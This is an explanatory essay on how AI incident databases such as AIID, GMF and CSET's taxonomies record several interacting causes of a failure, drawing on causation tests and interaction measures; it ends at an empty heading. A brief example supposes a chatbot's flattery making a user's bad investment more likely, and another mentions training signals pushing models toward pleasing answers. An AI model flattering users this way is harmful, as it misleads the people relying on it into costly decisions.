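# Recording several interacting causes in AI incident databases

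## What an incident record contains and what it means for causes to interact

AI incident databases collect public reports of events in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed someone. Engineers search them for failures like the ones they want to avoid, and researchers look for patterns across events. Some databases also attach coded causes to each event, so that a user can find, for example, every failure that began with bad training data. These codes work well enough when one thing went wrong, but less well when several things went wrong together, because a list of causes does not show how they combined.

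The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs, gathers news stories, court filings and other public documents about AI harm. Several schemes classify its records. One of them, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote a taxonomy of AI harms to classify the incidents in AIID. CSET applied a harm taxonomy to nearly 300 of them between June 2022 and June 2024, and has since stopped annotating them.

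The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, builds its entries from news articles. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM uses language models to identify which clusters of articles describe an incident and then to write each entry's descriptive fields.

### From event to label

Suppose a hospital's dosing assistant recommends twice the right amount of a drug and a patient falls ill. A newspaper writes about this event, the family files a complaint in court, and months later the vendor publishes a postmortem, an account of why the failure happened. Each of these documents is a source report. AIID's editors gather them under one incident record, an entry with a number, a title, a date and a short description. An annotator, who may be a person or a program, then picks a label for the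 record, such as "training data", from a taxonomy, which is a set of fields and labels for classifying records.

Two layers of writing, the reports and the record, lie between the event and the label. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, treat a report as evidence and the record as the database's own summary of the event. A later lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event normally joins the existing record as another report. The record's description usually runs to about 500 characters, and editors leave out technical claims that the sources do not establish. Atherton and McGregor also warn researchers that an incident's title is not a finding of technical causation. Someone who codes causes from the record alone may therefore have no causal account to work from, even if the reports contain one.

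The reports on an incident may conflict. AIID's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), gives the example of incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which had 18 reports at the time. People disagreed about how much technology and human factors each contributed, and the 18 reports did not settle the question. McGregor wanted the database to include several viewpoints and designed its labels on the same principle. The database treats a report's author and publication date as objective facts and taxonomic classifications as subjective, so each group manages its own taxonomy without having to reach consensus with the others. Two taxonomies can therefore assign different causes to the same record, which need not mean that either annotator made a mistake.

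To check a label, a reader has to trace it back to the record, then to the reports behind the record, and then to whatever evidence those reports give about the event. An error at any of these points can make the label wrong. For example, a careful annotator who codes a mistaken news story will produce a wrong label that looks no different from a correct one.

### What a field can hold

The type of field limits what an annotator can record about causes. A single-choice field accepts one value per incident, while a multi-label field accepts any number. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, which displays the first edition of CSET's taxonomy, has examples of both. One field records whether harm occurred or nearly occurred. Its counts (44 unclear, 41 harm caused, 15 near miss) add up to 100, as they would if each of 100 incidents had one value. Another field records the AI system's intended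 functions and has 210 labels (80 cognition, 66 perception, 57 action, 7 unclear). If both fields cover the same 100 incidents, the average incident has about two functions.

A multi-label field keeps every cause that the annotator found for a failure, but only as a set of labels. The set doesn't show how much each cause contributed, whether one cause led to another, or whether some causes produced the failure only in combination.

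### Four ways for two causes to share a failure

The usual first check on whether a factor belongs in the set of causes is the but-for test, which a factor passes if the harm would not have happened without it. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, describe this as the criterion lawyers and philosophers usually assume. AIID's editors apply a version of the test to the AI system as a whole when they decide whether to admit an event, but a coder of causes has to apply it to each factor.

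The test requires stating what would have replaced the factor in question. Wright and Puppe give the example of a driver who was ten miles an hour over the speed limit. Without the speeding, he could have been driving at any of several lower speeds, or playing golf instead. The practical answer in law is to change only that factor and keep everything else the same. This is often easier for software than for driving, because "without the update" can simply mean "with the previous version".

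In the invented hospital case, factor A is a fault in the training data and factor B is a fault in the software around the model. Both can be part of the same failure in at least four ways.

- Both necessary: an outdated dosing table in the training data leads the model to write double doses. The software has a check that would stop them, but someone has switched it off. Repair either fault and the patient is safe.
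- Either sufficient: the model learned the outdated table in training, and the software also pastes the same table into every query. Correct one and the other still produces the double dose.
- A produced B: the training data leads the model to write doses in an odd format. The check rejects thousands of harmless doses, the engineers get tired of this and switch it off, and a nurse's typing error then goes through.
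- Separate damage: the training data leads to one patient's overdose, while a bug in the software exposes another patient's file. One record covers both.

| How A and B relate | But-for test on A | But-for test on B | Stored labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | Cause | Cause | {A, B} |
| Either sufficient | Not a cause | Not a cause | {A, B} |
| A produced B | Cause | Cause | {A, B} |
| Separate damage | Cause of the overdose only | Cause of the exposed file only | {A, B} |

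An annotator who finds both faults and ticks both labels always stores {A, B}, so someone who later downloads the data cannot tell from the labels which row they came from.

The but-for test also can't distinguish all the rows. It gives the same two answers when both faults were necessary as when A produced B, although the lessons differ. If the bad format only led the engineers to switch off the check, sound training data protects patients only until somebody switches the check off for another reason.

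The but-for test does worse on the "either sufficient" row, where it identifies no cause for a failure that has two sufficient ones. Wright and Puppe discuss the standard example, in which two fires merge and destroy a house that each would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the test, which they regard as contrary to common sense and to what courts decide. They add that such cases are not rare. A coder who applied the test strictly would have to leave both labels off the incident record.

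A better check looks at sets of conditions. The classic account, Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965), begins with another house fire, this one started by an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire if nothing flammable had been nearby or if there had been a sprinkler in the right spot. The short-circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were sufficient together, but the other two would not have been sufficient without the short-circuit. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

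A is an INUS condition of a result P when, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the hospital example, A could be the outdated table, and X the switched-off check together with a nurse who trusts the number. Y would be all the other ways the same overdose could happen.

On Mackie's account, someone who says that A actually caused P usually also means that A and X were both present on the occasion and that no sufficient condition lacking A was present. When two fires merge, that last claim is false of each fire. Wright and Puppe note that Mackie later counted the two fires together as a cause but denied that either was one by itself, a position they call illogical.

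The legal scholar Richard Wright's 1985 test avoids the difficulty. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* defines a cause under this test as a necessary element in a sufficient set, or NESS. Each fire, together with a house to burn, oxygen and the right wind, forms a sufficient set, and the fire is necessary within that set. Both fires are therefore causes, and a coder can tick both labels.

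However, the set must be complete. If the first fire has already burned the house down when the second arrives, the second fire's set lacks a standing house, so the second fire did not destroy it. The same reasoning applies to faults that had no effect on an incident. For example, a postmortem may mention a bug that would have doubled the dose if the query had reached it. The bug is worth fixing, but it should not get a label in the incident record because it did not cause the incident.

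A practical lesson from this literature is to settle what the harm was before testing any factor. Some lawyers try to rescue the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail, for instance as "destruction by two fires", so that each fire becomes necessary. Wright and Puppe object that this assumes what it is meant to prove, and that the same method would make the victim's hat a cause if the description mentioned the hat. In the "separate damage" row, the result depends on whether "the harm" means the overdose, the exposed file or both.

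Annotators also need to settle what counts as background. Mackie observes that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question. It could be about what causes influenza in human beings in general, or about why some people fall ill and others do not when the virus is present. Likewise, one annotator may take the switched-off check for granted and name the outdated table as the cause, while another takes the table for granted and names the check. If each can record only one cause, their entries will differ even though they agree on the facts.

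### Measuring interaction

In these examples each factor was either present or absent, and the harm either happened or did not. Many failures in trained models are a matter of degree. Optimization pressure is the push that a training signal or a business target exerts on a system's behaviour. A signal that rewards answers users like pushes a model towards pleasing answers, and a company target for daily use may push in the same direction. Such pressure seldom makes a particular failure certain, but it makes failures more or less frequent. Several pressures can also act at once, some of them against each other. The question "Would it have happened without A?" then has only a probable answer, and it makes more sense to compare failure rates with and without A.

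Epidemiologists have a standard way to do this for two risk factors, which Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, call the interaction contrast. Let R(AB) be the failure rate with both changes in place, R(A) the rate with A alone, R(B) the rate with B alone, and R(none) the rate with neither. The contrast is

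R(AB) − R(A) − R(B) + R(none).

In an invented example, a model fails on 2% of test questions with neither change, 3% with only A, 4% with only B and 20% with both. A alone adds 1 percentage point and B alone adds 2, so if the effects simply added up, the failure rate with both would be 2 + 1 + 2 = 5%. The rate is 20% instead, and the contrast, 20 − 3 − 4 + 2, gives the surplus of 15 points.

Causes interact on this scale when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The contrast is zero when there is no interaction, positive when the joint effect exceeds the sum (synergy), and negative when it falls short (antagonism).

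The figures give no basis for dividing the 15 points between A and B. The rate drops to 4% without A and to 3% without B, so removing either cause eliminates the entire surplus. An annotator who had to name the main cause might choose B because it does slightly more damage alone, but that choice would rest on a one-point difference and ignore the 15-point surplus.

The contrast also distinguishes rows that the but-for test treats alike. If 1 means certain harm and 0 means none, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when both faults are necessary. When either is sufficient, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second fault adds no further harm. When A produced B, the rate for A alone has to come from a test that keeps the check switched on despite A. The nurse's typing error then does no harm, but it does harm whenever the check is off, with or without A, so the contrast is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0.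 It is also 0 for separate damage, whether the harm measured is the overdose or the exposed file. Real failures will not give such clean values, but the sign of the contrast is still informative.

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* presents both this additive measure and a multiplicative one, which divides R(AB) × R(none) by R(A) × R(B). A ratio of 1 means no interaction. The two measures can give different results. Suppose the failure rates are 2% with neither cause, 4% with A alone, 6% with B alone and 12% with both (these numbers are invented). The additive contrast is 4 points, but the ratio is 1 because A doubles the rate, B triples it, and together they multiply it by six. A claim that causes interacted is therefore incomplete unless it names the scale. Hu and colleagues agree with those epidemiologists who find the additive scale more meaningful. It also suits incident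 work because it measures the extra failures that people experience.

Neither scale reveals the mechanism. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical researchers, makes this point about disease, and it also applies to AI incidents. A surplus of 15 points shows that the two changes did more together than expected from their separate effects, but not what happened inside the model.

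The four rates are hard to get in practice. An incident that happens with both changes live is evidence only about R(AB). The other three rates have to come from tests that remove one change at a time, and usually only the developer can run those tests. Without them, or a postmortem that describes them, a coder may have good reason to tick both labels but no measurement showing that the causes interacted.

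## Labelling technical causes in the AI Incident Database

An incident record in AIID has no field for causes. The second version of Atherton and McGregor's editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, lists what an editor fills in: a title, a date, a description, the alleged developer and deployer of the system, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, the implicated systems (the products, models or workflows involved in the event), and an optional editor's note. The reason a system failed can be recorded only in the free text or in a taxonomy applied to the record later.

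Editors can record some causes in the free text. The guide's description template has a slot for the mechanism, which in the hospital example might read "recommended twice the right dose". That covers what the assistant did, but not the outdated table or the switched-off check. If the vendor publishes a postmortem months later, an editor rewrites the description only when the new information changes the account of the essential event, the harm or the AI mechanism. Atherton and McGregor also want editors to link especially important documents, such as technical postmortems, in the record or in the editor's note. Anyone coding causes should look for that link first, though the guide warns that an institution's own account may be self-protective about responsibility.

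### The causal test for admission

Editors do make one causal judgement when they decide whether an event belongs in the database. The AI system must have played an important role in the chain of events that led to the harm, but it need not be the sole or dominant cause. According to Atherton and McGregor, a practical but-for question is usually enough. The editor asks whether much the same harm would still have been likely without whatever the system did, failed to do or had permission to do. If not, the event qualifies.

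This works well when several causes were all necessary. An editor can add the hospital overdose to the database without deciding whether the assistant mattered more than the missing check.

It also works in some cases where either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. The guide defines an AI system broadly enough to include interfaces, databases, human operators and organisational workflows. If the model had learned the outdated dosing table and the surrounding software also pasted that table into every query, both faults would be inside the system. Without the system, the overdose would not have happened, so the event passes.

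The but-for question becomes a problem when the second sufficient cause lies outside the AI system. Suppose a pharmacist who never used the assistant had ordered the same double dose from an old printed chart, and the nurse would have followed either instruction. The patient would then have received the same dose without the assistant. A strict reading of the but-for question keeps this event out of the database, even though an AI system recommended an overdose and a patient received it.

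An editor who wants to admit the event can find support in the guide. The but-for question is only "usually" sufficient, the underlying standard is whether the AI played an important role in the chain of events, and editors may depart from any rule that would make a record less accurate. The NESS test would also count the assistant as a cause. However, the guide's 60-second check before publication includes the condition that "AI passes the but-for test", without exceptions. An editor working quickly from the checklist could reject an event that qualifies under the longer definition. It is better here to apply the longer definition and explain the choice in the editor's note.

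Sometimes nobody can answer the but-for question. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) treat the causal link between system and harm as something that may be impossible to establish, not just unpublished. Even the developer may not know enough, for instance because customers have changed the system or the logs no longer exist. Paeth and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting would reduce the missing information but not eliminate it.

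### Variants and their causes

Causes also matter in deciding whether a new event is a variant of a known incident. Atherton and McGregor define a variant as a separate event that involves the same AI system as the known incident, very similar harms, and "substantially similar causative factors". An editor who wants to compare these factors has no field to look them up in. The descriptions may help, and so may taxonomy labels, if anyone has applied them. Otherwise the editor has to go back to the reports.

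Incident reports may not reveal the technical cause either. AIID has many entries for crashes involving the same car models, and Paeth and colleagues note that the causes can differ: one car braked unexpectedly on a highway, another misidentified a stop sign. But the reports often contain no technical details that would distinguish one crash from another. A variant may have no outside report at all, since variants, unlike other incidents, need no reporting outside AIID, according to the public notice on pages such as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 283*.

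That notice also describes a variant as having "the same causes" as the known case, which is stricter than the guide's "substantially similar". The difference matters when causes interact. For example, a second hospital's assistant might also have learned the outdated table, but with the check on and a nurse overriding it. The two overdoses would share one necessary factor and differ in the other. The second would not be a variant under the notice's wording, but it could be under the guide's, which has no rule for how many factors must match.

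When the mechanism differs substantially, Atherton and McGregor prefer a looser "related incident" link, which they caution is not proof of a common cause. They also provide a template for the editor's note explaining why an event became a new incident instead of a variant, with "mechanism" among the possible reasons. There is no matching template for the opposite decision, so editors are prompted to record that two events had different causes but not that they had the same causes.

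### From a system's goal to its failure causes

Under the guide, editors who use AI tools must distinguish what a source reports from what they infer, and either attribute the inference or leave it out. GMF takes a different approach because outsiders seldom know an incident's technical causes. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2023) designed it so that experts could infer likely causes from public reports and show their reasoning.

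GMF has separate lists of labels for the system's goals, the methods and technologies behind it, and the technical causes of failure. Each label has a name of one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words. Pittaras and McGregor kept the labels general, preferring "Clustering" to "K-Means Clustering", so that each would apply to many incidents. Annotators can add labels when they need them, and the lists have no hierarchy.

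The paper uses incident 72 as its worked example. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, because Facebook's software had translated it as "attack them". The AI Incident Database's *Report 1310* page shows 26 reports attached to the incident.

1. Label the goal. The reports state plainly what the software was for, so the annotator chooses "Translation".
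2. Look up past incidents with the same goal. AIID has incident 59, about gender bias in Google Translate, and incident 216, in which a Chinese app translated "Black foreigner" as a racial slur.
3. Gather what specialists know about such systems. Here that includes the usual designs of translation models, the biases of machine learning, and the difficulty of languages for which little training text exists.
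4. Label the methods. One report mentions that Facebook had announced a move to neural machine translation that August. The annotator chooses "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning".
5. Search the past incidents again, this time by method.
6. Label the failure causes. With all of this in view, the annotator chooses "Distributional Bias", roughly a skew in the data from which the system learned, and "Limited Training Data".

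For each label, the annotator selects supporting passages from the reports, explains the reasoning in a free-text comment, and marks the label as "known" or "potential".

Pittaras and McGregor write the sixth step as a choice of failure causes F given the incident's contents I, its goal G, its methods M, the failure labels of similar past incidents F_H and the community's technical knowledge T. The notation resembles conditional probability, but it only lists what the annotator should consider and involves no calculation.

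Annotators can more easily interpret a translation error from a news story with few details when they compare it with other translation errors. But if the first few translation incidents were labelled "Distributional Bias", annotators of the next one will see that label and may be more likely to choose it. This makes label counts harder to interpret. Two labels may often appear together because the causes tend to combine, or because annotators followed the earlier examples.

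### How well the labels explain incident 72

The passages that Pittaras and McGregor selected support the goal and the general method, but they provide weaker evidence for the failure causes. One passage explains that Arabic has many dialects and is hard for machine translation, but none describes the data on which Facebook trained its system. "Limited Training Data" is a reasonable inference from how translation systems usually fail, but it is not based on an investigation of this mistranslation. *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, treats the published description of the error as puzzling.

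The same post quotes the newspaper Haaretz as reporting that the police relied on the automatic translation and that no Arabic-speaking officer read the Arabic original before the arrest. Such an officer would presumably have recognised a greeting. The mistranslation and the failure to check it were therefore both necessary for the arrest, like the outdated table and the switched-off check in the hospital. Only the mistranslation appears among the failure causes in the worked example, because GMF's failure list is for technical causes. A translation engineer can learn something about training data from the labels on incident 72, but a police force that buys translation software will have to read the reports to learn about the failure to check the translation.

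Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that incidents typically have several kinds of cause and that safe design depends on organisational processes as well as engineering. They planned to add the perspectives of specialists in ethics, governance and human factors.

The two technical labels would also be the same whether or not one problem caused the other. Too little Arabic text may have produced the skew, in which case more text would have fixed both problems. Or the data may have been scarce and skewed for separate reasons, in which case more text of the same kind would have left the skew in place.

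The incident description on the AI Incident Database's *Incidents involved as both Developer and Deployer* page gives the Hebrew translation as "hurt them". Haaretz reported that the Hebrew was "attack them" and the English was "hurt them". The cause is the same either way, but the discrepancy is a good reason to code from the reports and not from the summary.

### The pilot, and a link that the labels cannot hold

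Pittaras and McGregor tried GMF on 41 incidents. The annotators were PhD-level researchers and engineers in machine learning and AI safety. They assigned each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, and marked slightly more than half of all labels as "potential".

The figure of 3.78 is the most relevant to interacting causes. An incident with four failure causes contains six pairs of causes, and the labels do not show how the two causes in any pair are related. GMF's makers call its parts "interrelated", but they mean relations between the lists, from goals through methods to failures. These relations help an annotator find a cause but do not connect one failure cause to another.

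The paper itself contains an example of what goes missing. A system may exhibit "Distributional Bias" that its developers cannot correctly diagnose or fix because of "Lack of Transparency" in the underlying model. The lack of transparency does not make the output biased. It takes away the chance to correct it. In the flat list this becomes

{Distributional Bias, Lack of Transparency}.

Two kinds of incident would receive the same two labels, one for bias and one for opacity. In the first, developers need tools to see inside the model before they can deal with its bias. In the second, a biased model rejects one applicant and an unexplained decision leaves another unable to appeal, so fixing either problem helps only one of them. Someone who filters the database for both labels would get both kinds of incident mixed together.

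Only the free comment can record the connection between causes. An annotator could write, "The developer saw the skewed results but could not trace them to the training data, because the model gave no usable explanation." A human reader can understand that sentence, but finding it again is harder. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the six label fields have a note that users can search them in AIID's Discover application, while the fields for passages and comments have no such note. Comments are also optional, for use "if needed".

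The problem is made worse because the record has one comment field for all known technical failures and another for all potential ones, but none for a pair of labels. If an annotator is sure of the bias label and less sure of the transparency label, the two go into different fields with separate comments, and there is no shared place to explain how they connect. The annotator should put the full explanation in both comments.

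A flat list also mixes causes of different kinds. The most common known failure on the GMF page is "Generalization Failure", with 68 incidents, and the most common potential failure is "Limited Dataset", with 26. A system fails to generalise when it does badly on cases unlike those in its training data, often because that data was too limited. An annotator who applies both labels may be describing one fault twice, first by its effect and then by its source. Counting labels would make that incident look more complicated than it was. Pittaras and McGregor hoped to build a hierarchy out of the labels as more annotations came in. This could help with such overlaps, but it would not record how two causes interacted in a particular incident.

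Time is another constraint. In the pilot, an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when the annotator had to create new labels and about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed. Pittaras and McGregor expected the shorter time to become normal as the lists of labels filled up, but they add that it depends on the number and length of the reports. For incident 72, five minutes would allow less than 12 seconds per report. That may be enough to pick familiar labels, but it is hardly enough to work out how the causes interact and explain this in a comment.

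### Incidents that GMF fits badly

GMF is meant for incidents with a technical failure, but AIID also includes many without one. A fraudster's deepfake, for example, can pass the but-for test even though the software that made it worked as designed. Paeth and colleagues also mention harms to society at large that no technical failure explains, and they advise that annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents. An incident may therefore lack failure labels because nobody has coded it or because GMF was not meant to cover it.

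Paeth and colleagues point out that during a long incident, the system may change while the harm continues, as developers release new versions or add safeguards, and each change can bring new sources of failure. Suppose that a benefits agency's first model wrongly flagged families because of skewed data, and that its replacement corrected the skew but wrongly flagged other families because of a software error. If one record listed both failures, they would look like causes that acted together, although they were never present at the same time. Atherton and McGregor similarly warn researchers that a product may keep its name for years while the technology behind it changes. A coder who labels a long incident should write in the comment which version each cause belongs to.

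### How much of the database has GMF labels

The pilot's 41 incidents were 12.4% of the database at the time. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels, about a quarter of the more than 750 incidents then in AIID.

Labelling appears to have stopped or nearly stopped since then. The GMF page gives the number of incidents for each of its most common labels. The database's French copy of the page from April 2025 and its English copy from July 2026 show the same numbers for all eleven labels that can be compared, including 68 for "Generalization Failure", 47 for "Unsafe Exposure or Access" and 42 for "Lack of Transparency". Annotators could have labelled a few more incidents without using any of these eleven labels, but regular labelling of new incidents would almost certainly have changed at least one count.

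The database has kept growing, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a total of 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports as of March 2026. If the number of incidents with GMF labels is still about 188, coverage has fallen to roughly 14%. Coverage would be higher among the incidents that GMF suits, since the total includes deepfakes and other misuse.

AIID has not retired GMF, which its *List of taxonomies* still included among the applied taxonomies in September 2026. The project's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy*, from May 2025 and posted on its staging site, states a preference for organisations that will keep applying their taxonomies to new incidents. The policy covers new taxonomies, so it does not affect GMF's place, but GMF no longer seems to meet that standard.

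Going by the pilot's figures, catching up would not take an enormous effort. Labelling the roughly 1,180 unlabelled incidents would take 60 to 100 hours of expert time at 3 to 5 minutes each, or 390 to 590 hours at 20 to 30 minutes each. The true figure is probably nearer the upper range, because newer systems fail in ways that the lists may not cover yet.

The labelled incidents lean towards older kinds of AI. The most common known goal is "Autonomous Driving", with 37 incidents. "Face Recognition" is second with 24, while "Chatbot" has 18. The most common known technology is "Visual Object Detection", with 74. An annotator who labels a language model failure today will find few similar incidents to learn from when following GMF's second step.

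Automation is the most likely way to label the rest. *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, a post on AIID's blog, argues for using language models mainly because the number of reported incidents could increase dramatically. AIID already displays machine-made labels from another scheme, the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Incident 283, in which Facebook's moderation tool mistook part of the Declaration of Independence for hate speech, has both GMF and MIT classifications. The MIT labels classify the problem as a lack of capability or robustness, and as unintentional and occurring after deployment. They also give "AI" as the entity, a field for whichever party appears as the main cause of the risk, but they do not identify the technical fault.

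## Coding causes with CSET's taxonomy

The first edition of CSET's taxonomy, CSETv0, had only three kinds of technical failure for annotators to choose from, and the second had none. GMF's annotators, by contrast, can add a new failure label whenever they need one.

CSETv0 launched in July 2021 as AIID's first complete taxonomy, according to McGregor (*The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, 2021). A changing group of Georgetown students used it to annotate incidents, and Hoffmann and Frase (*Adding Structure to AI Harm*, 2023) count 100 published annotations.

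### Specification, robustness and assurance

In the field for technical causes, "Causative factors within AI system", annotators could tick any of three kinds of failure, or "Unknown/unclear". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already sorted AI safety problems into specification and robustness, and CSET's series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* set out all three categories. The invented scenarios below, which illustrate the first two categories, come from *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a CSET brief based on the taxonomy.

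- Specification: the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator truly intended. In the scenario, navigation apps send drivers down side roads because those roads are empty. They are empty because residents have fled a wildfire, which then traps the cars. The apps' routing rules took no account of fire.
- Robustness: the system operated unsafely because of something in its environment or its inputs. A skin cancer app does well in field tests on mainly northern European data, then misses many cancers on darker skin.
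- Assurance: people could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was running. Real car crashes provide an example that fits. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that the US road safety regulator found many in which the autopilot handed control to the driver less than one second before impact.

Specification and robustness failures make a system do the wrong thing, while an assurance failure keeps people from noticing or stopping it, so one incident can easily involve both kinds. In the hospital example, the outdated dosing table is a robustness failure if medical practice changed after training, and the switched-off check is an assurance failure. Applying both labels describes the overdose fairly well but doesn't record that both faults were necessary.

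The boundary between specification and robustness is harder to draw. The designers of the skin cancer app did not intend it to miss cancers, so by CSETv0's wording it also had a specification failure. Arnold and Toner define specification failure more narrowly, as a system having a goal subtly different from what people wanted. The app's goal of detecting cancer was what people wanted, so under this definition it had only a robustness failure. An annotator who followed CSETv0's wording could select both labels and record one fault twice.

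In other incidents, both labels would be right. Arnold and Toner imagine a power company whose software shifts production between plants to profit from price differences but ignores wear on the turbines. During an unprecedented heat wave, the software drives the turbines so hard that dozens fail and the power goes out. The brief lists this scenario under specification, but the heat wave is also a change in the system's environment, which CSETv0 counts as robustness. Ignoring wear might have done little damage in an ordinary summer, and software that accounted for it might have avoided the outage even in the heat wave. A user who finds {Specification, Robustness} on a record cannot tell whether two causes interacted, as in this scenario, or whether the annotator described one fault in two ways.

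The field can also hide causes, because it records kinds of failure and has only three values. If the hospital's model and the surrounding software both supplied the outdated table, for example, the record would get a single label for two causes, since both faults would be robustness failures.

Causes outside the AI system get no label. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a windstorm disrupts the sensors at a chemical plant. The control system keeps reading "safe" and the operators leave the exhaust vents open. Elsewhere in the plant, managers start an unscheduled production run for an urgent order, which produces a cloud of chlorine that escapes through the vents. The control system's misreading is a robustness failure. The unscheduled run was just as necessary for the disaster, but it gets no label because it did not happen "within" the AI system.

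### What the counts show

The AI Incident Database's totals for the field are 45 incidents for specification, 35 for robustness, 22 for unknown/unclear and 16 for assurance. These add up to 118 labels, but several other fields, such as the one for whether anyone died, add up to exactly 100 incidents, so some incidents must have more than one label.

The label totals give a range for how many incidents have more than one known factor, assuming that all 100 incidents have at least one label and that annotators never ticked "unknown/unclear" together with a known factor. Removing the 22 unknown incidents leaves 78, which share 45 + 35 + 16 = 96 labels, or 18 more than one each. If no incident has more than two factors, 18 incidents have two. If every incident with more than one factor has three, there are only 9 of them, because each accounts for two of the extra labels. So between 9 and 18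 incidents, or 12% to 23% of the 78, have more than one factor.

Both assumptions could be wrong. The field is defined as the types of failure, "if any", that describe the incident, so annotators may have left it blank for some incidents. The counts for the system's autonomy and for its type of user each total only 91. If the cause field also covers only 91 incidents, the 96 labels are spread across 69 incidents, and between 14 and 27 of those have more than one factor.

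The estimate falls without the other assumption, that annotators never ticked "unknown/unclear" alongside a known factor. With 100 labelled incidents, they could have done so 18 times, and then there might be no incidents with two known factors. That would be an odd way to use the value, but it is consistent with the totals.

It is even harder to work out which factors occurred together. The table shows the possible ranges, still assuming that "unknown/unclear" always stands alone.

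| | All 100 incidents have a label | Only 91 have a label |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with a known factor | 78 | 69 |
| More than one factor | 9 to 18 | 14 to 27 |
| Both specification and robustness | 2 to 18 | 11 to 27 |
| Assurance plus another factor | 0 to 16 | 0 to 16 |

The minimum in the third row is 2 because specification and robustness have 80 labels between them and only 78 incidents are available. At least two incidents must therefore have both labels.

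The last row matters most to someone deciding what to fix. The published totals are consistent with all 16 assurance failures occurring alongside another factor, or with none of them doing so. If all did, weak monitoring was letting other faults through, and better monitoring might have caught them. If none did, the loss of control was the only technical failure the annotators found in those incidents.

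AIID offers its complete database for download, so readers who need the exact number of multi-factor incidents, rather than these ranges, can count them in the incident-level data.

On the first set of assumptions, the 78 incidents have an average of 1.2 known factors each. The GMF pilot found an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident. The two projects covered different incidents and used different annotators, but much of the gap probably comes from their different lists of causes. GMF has separate labels for "Limited Dataset" and "Generalization Failure", while a CSETv0 annotator might record both as robustness. The higher average is therefore not good evidence that GMF's incidents were more complicated.

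The coded incidents may not be representative of AI failures, so the 45 specification labels don't show that specification causes almost half of them. McGregor warned at the launch that people at member organisations of the Partnership on AI, which then hosted the database, had contributed much of the original data, and that this was partly why companies such as Google and Facebook were among the most reported. The coded incidents also date from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were in wide use.

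The introduction to the CSETv0 page describes independent classification by two annotators, peer review and random quality checks, but it refers to the second edition of the taxonomy. It is therefore not evidence that the first edition's cause labels went through the same process.

### One causal question in the second edition

CSETv1, the second edition, drew on about a year of annotating incidents with the first. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, which lists the fields one of the two annotators filled in, has no fields for specification, robustness or assurance, and none that replace them. Annotators now answer yes, no or maybe to a single causal question, whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the adverse outcome.

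To answer "yes", an annotator must find that the technology played a part in the harm, that there is a direct link between the harm and what the technology did, and that different behaviour might have prevented it. Hoffmann and Frase add that the AI does not have to be the sole cause.

CSET uses two crashes to show what counts as an AI harm. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the crash cannot be linked to anything the AI did, so it was not an AI harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her too late, which makes her death an AI harm.

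This is a but-for test on the whole system, like the question AIID's editors ask before admitting an event, so it cannot separate the faults within a system. The answer for the hospital's assistant is "yes" whether both of its faults were necessary or either alone was sufficient.

The question is harder to answer when one fault leads to another. Suppose the model's odd dose format led the engineers to switch off the check, and a nurse's typing error then went through. The patient might have been safe if the model had used the normal format, but it is debatable whether a link that runs through the engineers' decision and the nurse's mistake is "direct". "Maybe" could be a fair answer, but readers could not tell from it that the doubt is about how long a causal chain can be and still count as direct.

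CSET's documents also differ on how strong the causal link between the AI and the harm must be. The field list requires that the harm "may not" have occurred if the technology had acted differently, while Hoffmann and Frase's glossary requires that it "would not" have occurred without the AI's behaviour. The difference matters when a cause only makes a failure more likely. For example, if a chatbot's flattery raises the chance that a user makes a bad investment, the incident easily meets the weaker requirement but may not meet the stronger one. An annotator who codes such an incident should record in the notes which version they applied.

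The causal question appears twice in the field list, once for tangible harm and once for intangible harm, so an annotator can judge each link separately when one incident caused both. Hoffmann and Frase describe how the Dutch tax authority, using a risk prediction system, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Families lost money, which is a tangible harm, and the system led to disproportionate accusations against immigrant families, which is an intangible one. However, two "yes" answers do not show whether the same fault caused both harms.

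### Fragments of a cause, and why the field disappeared

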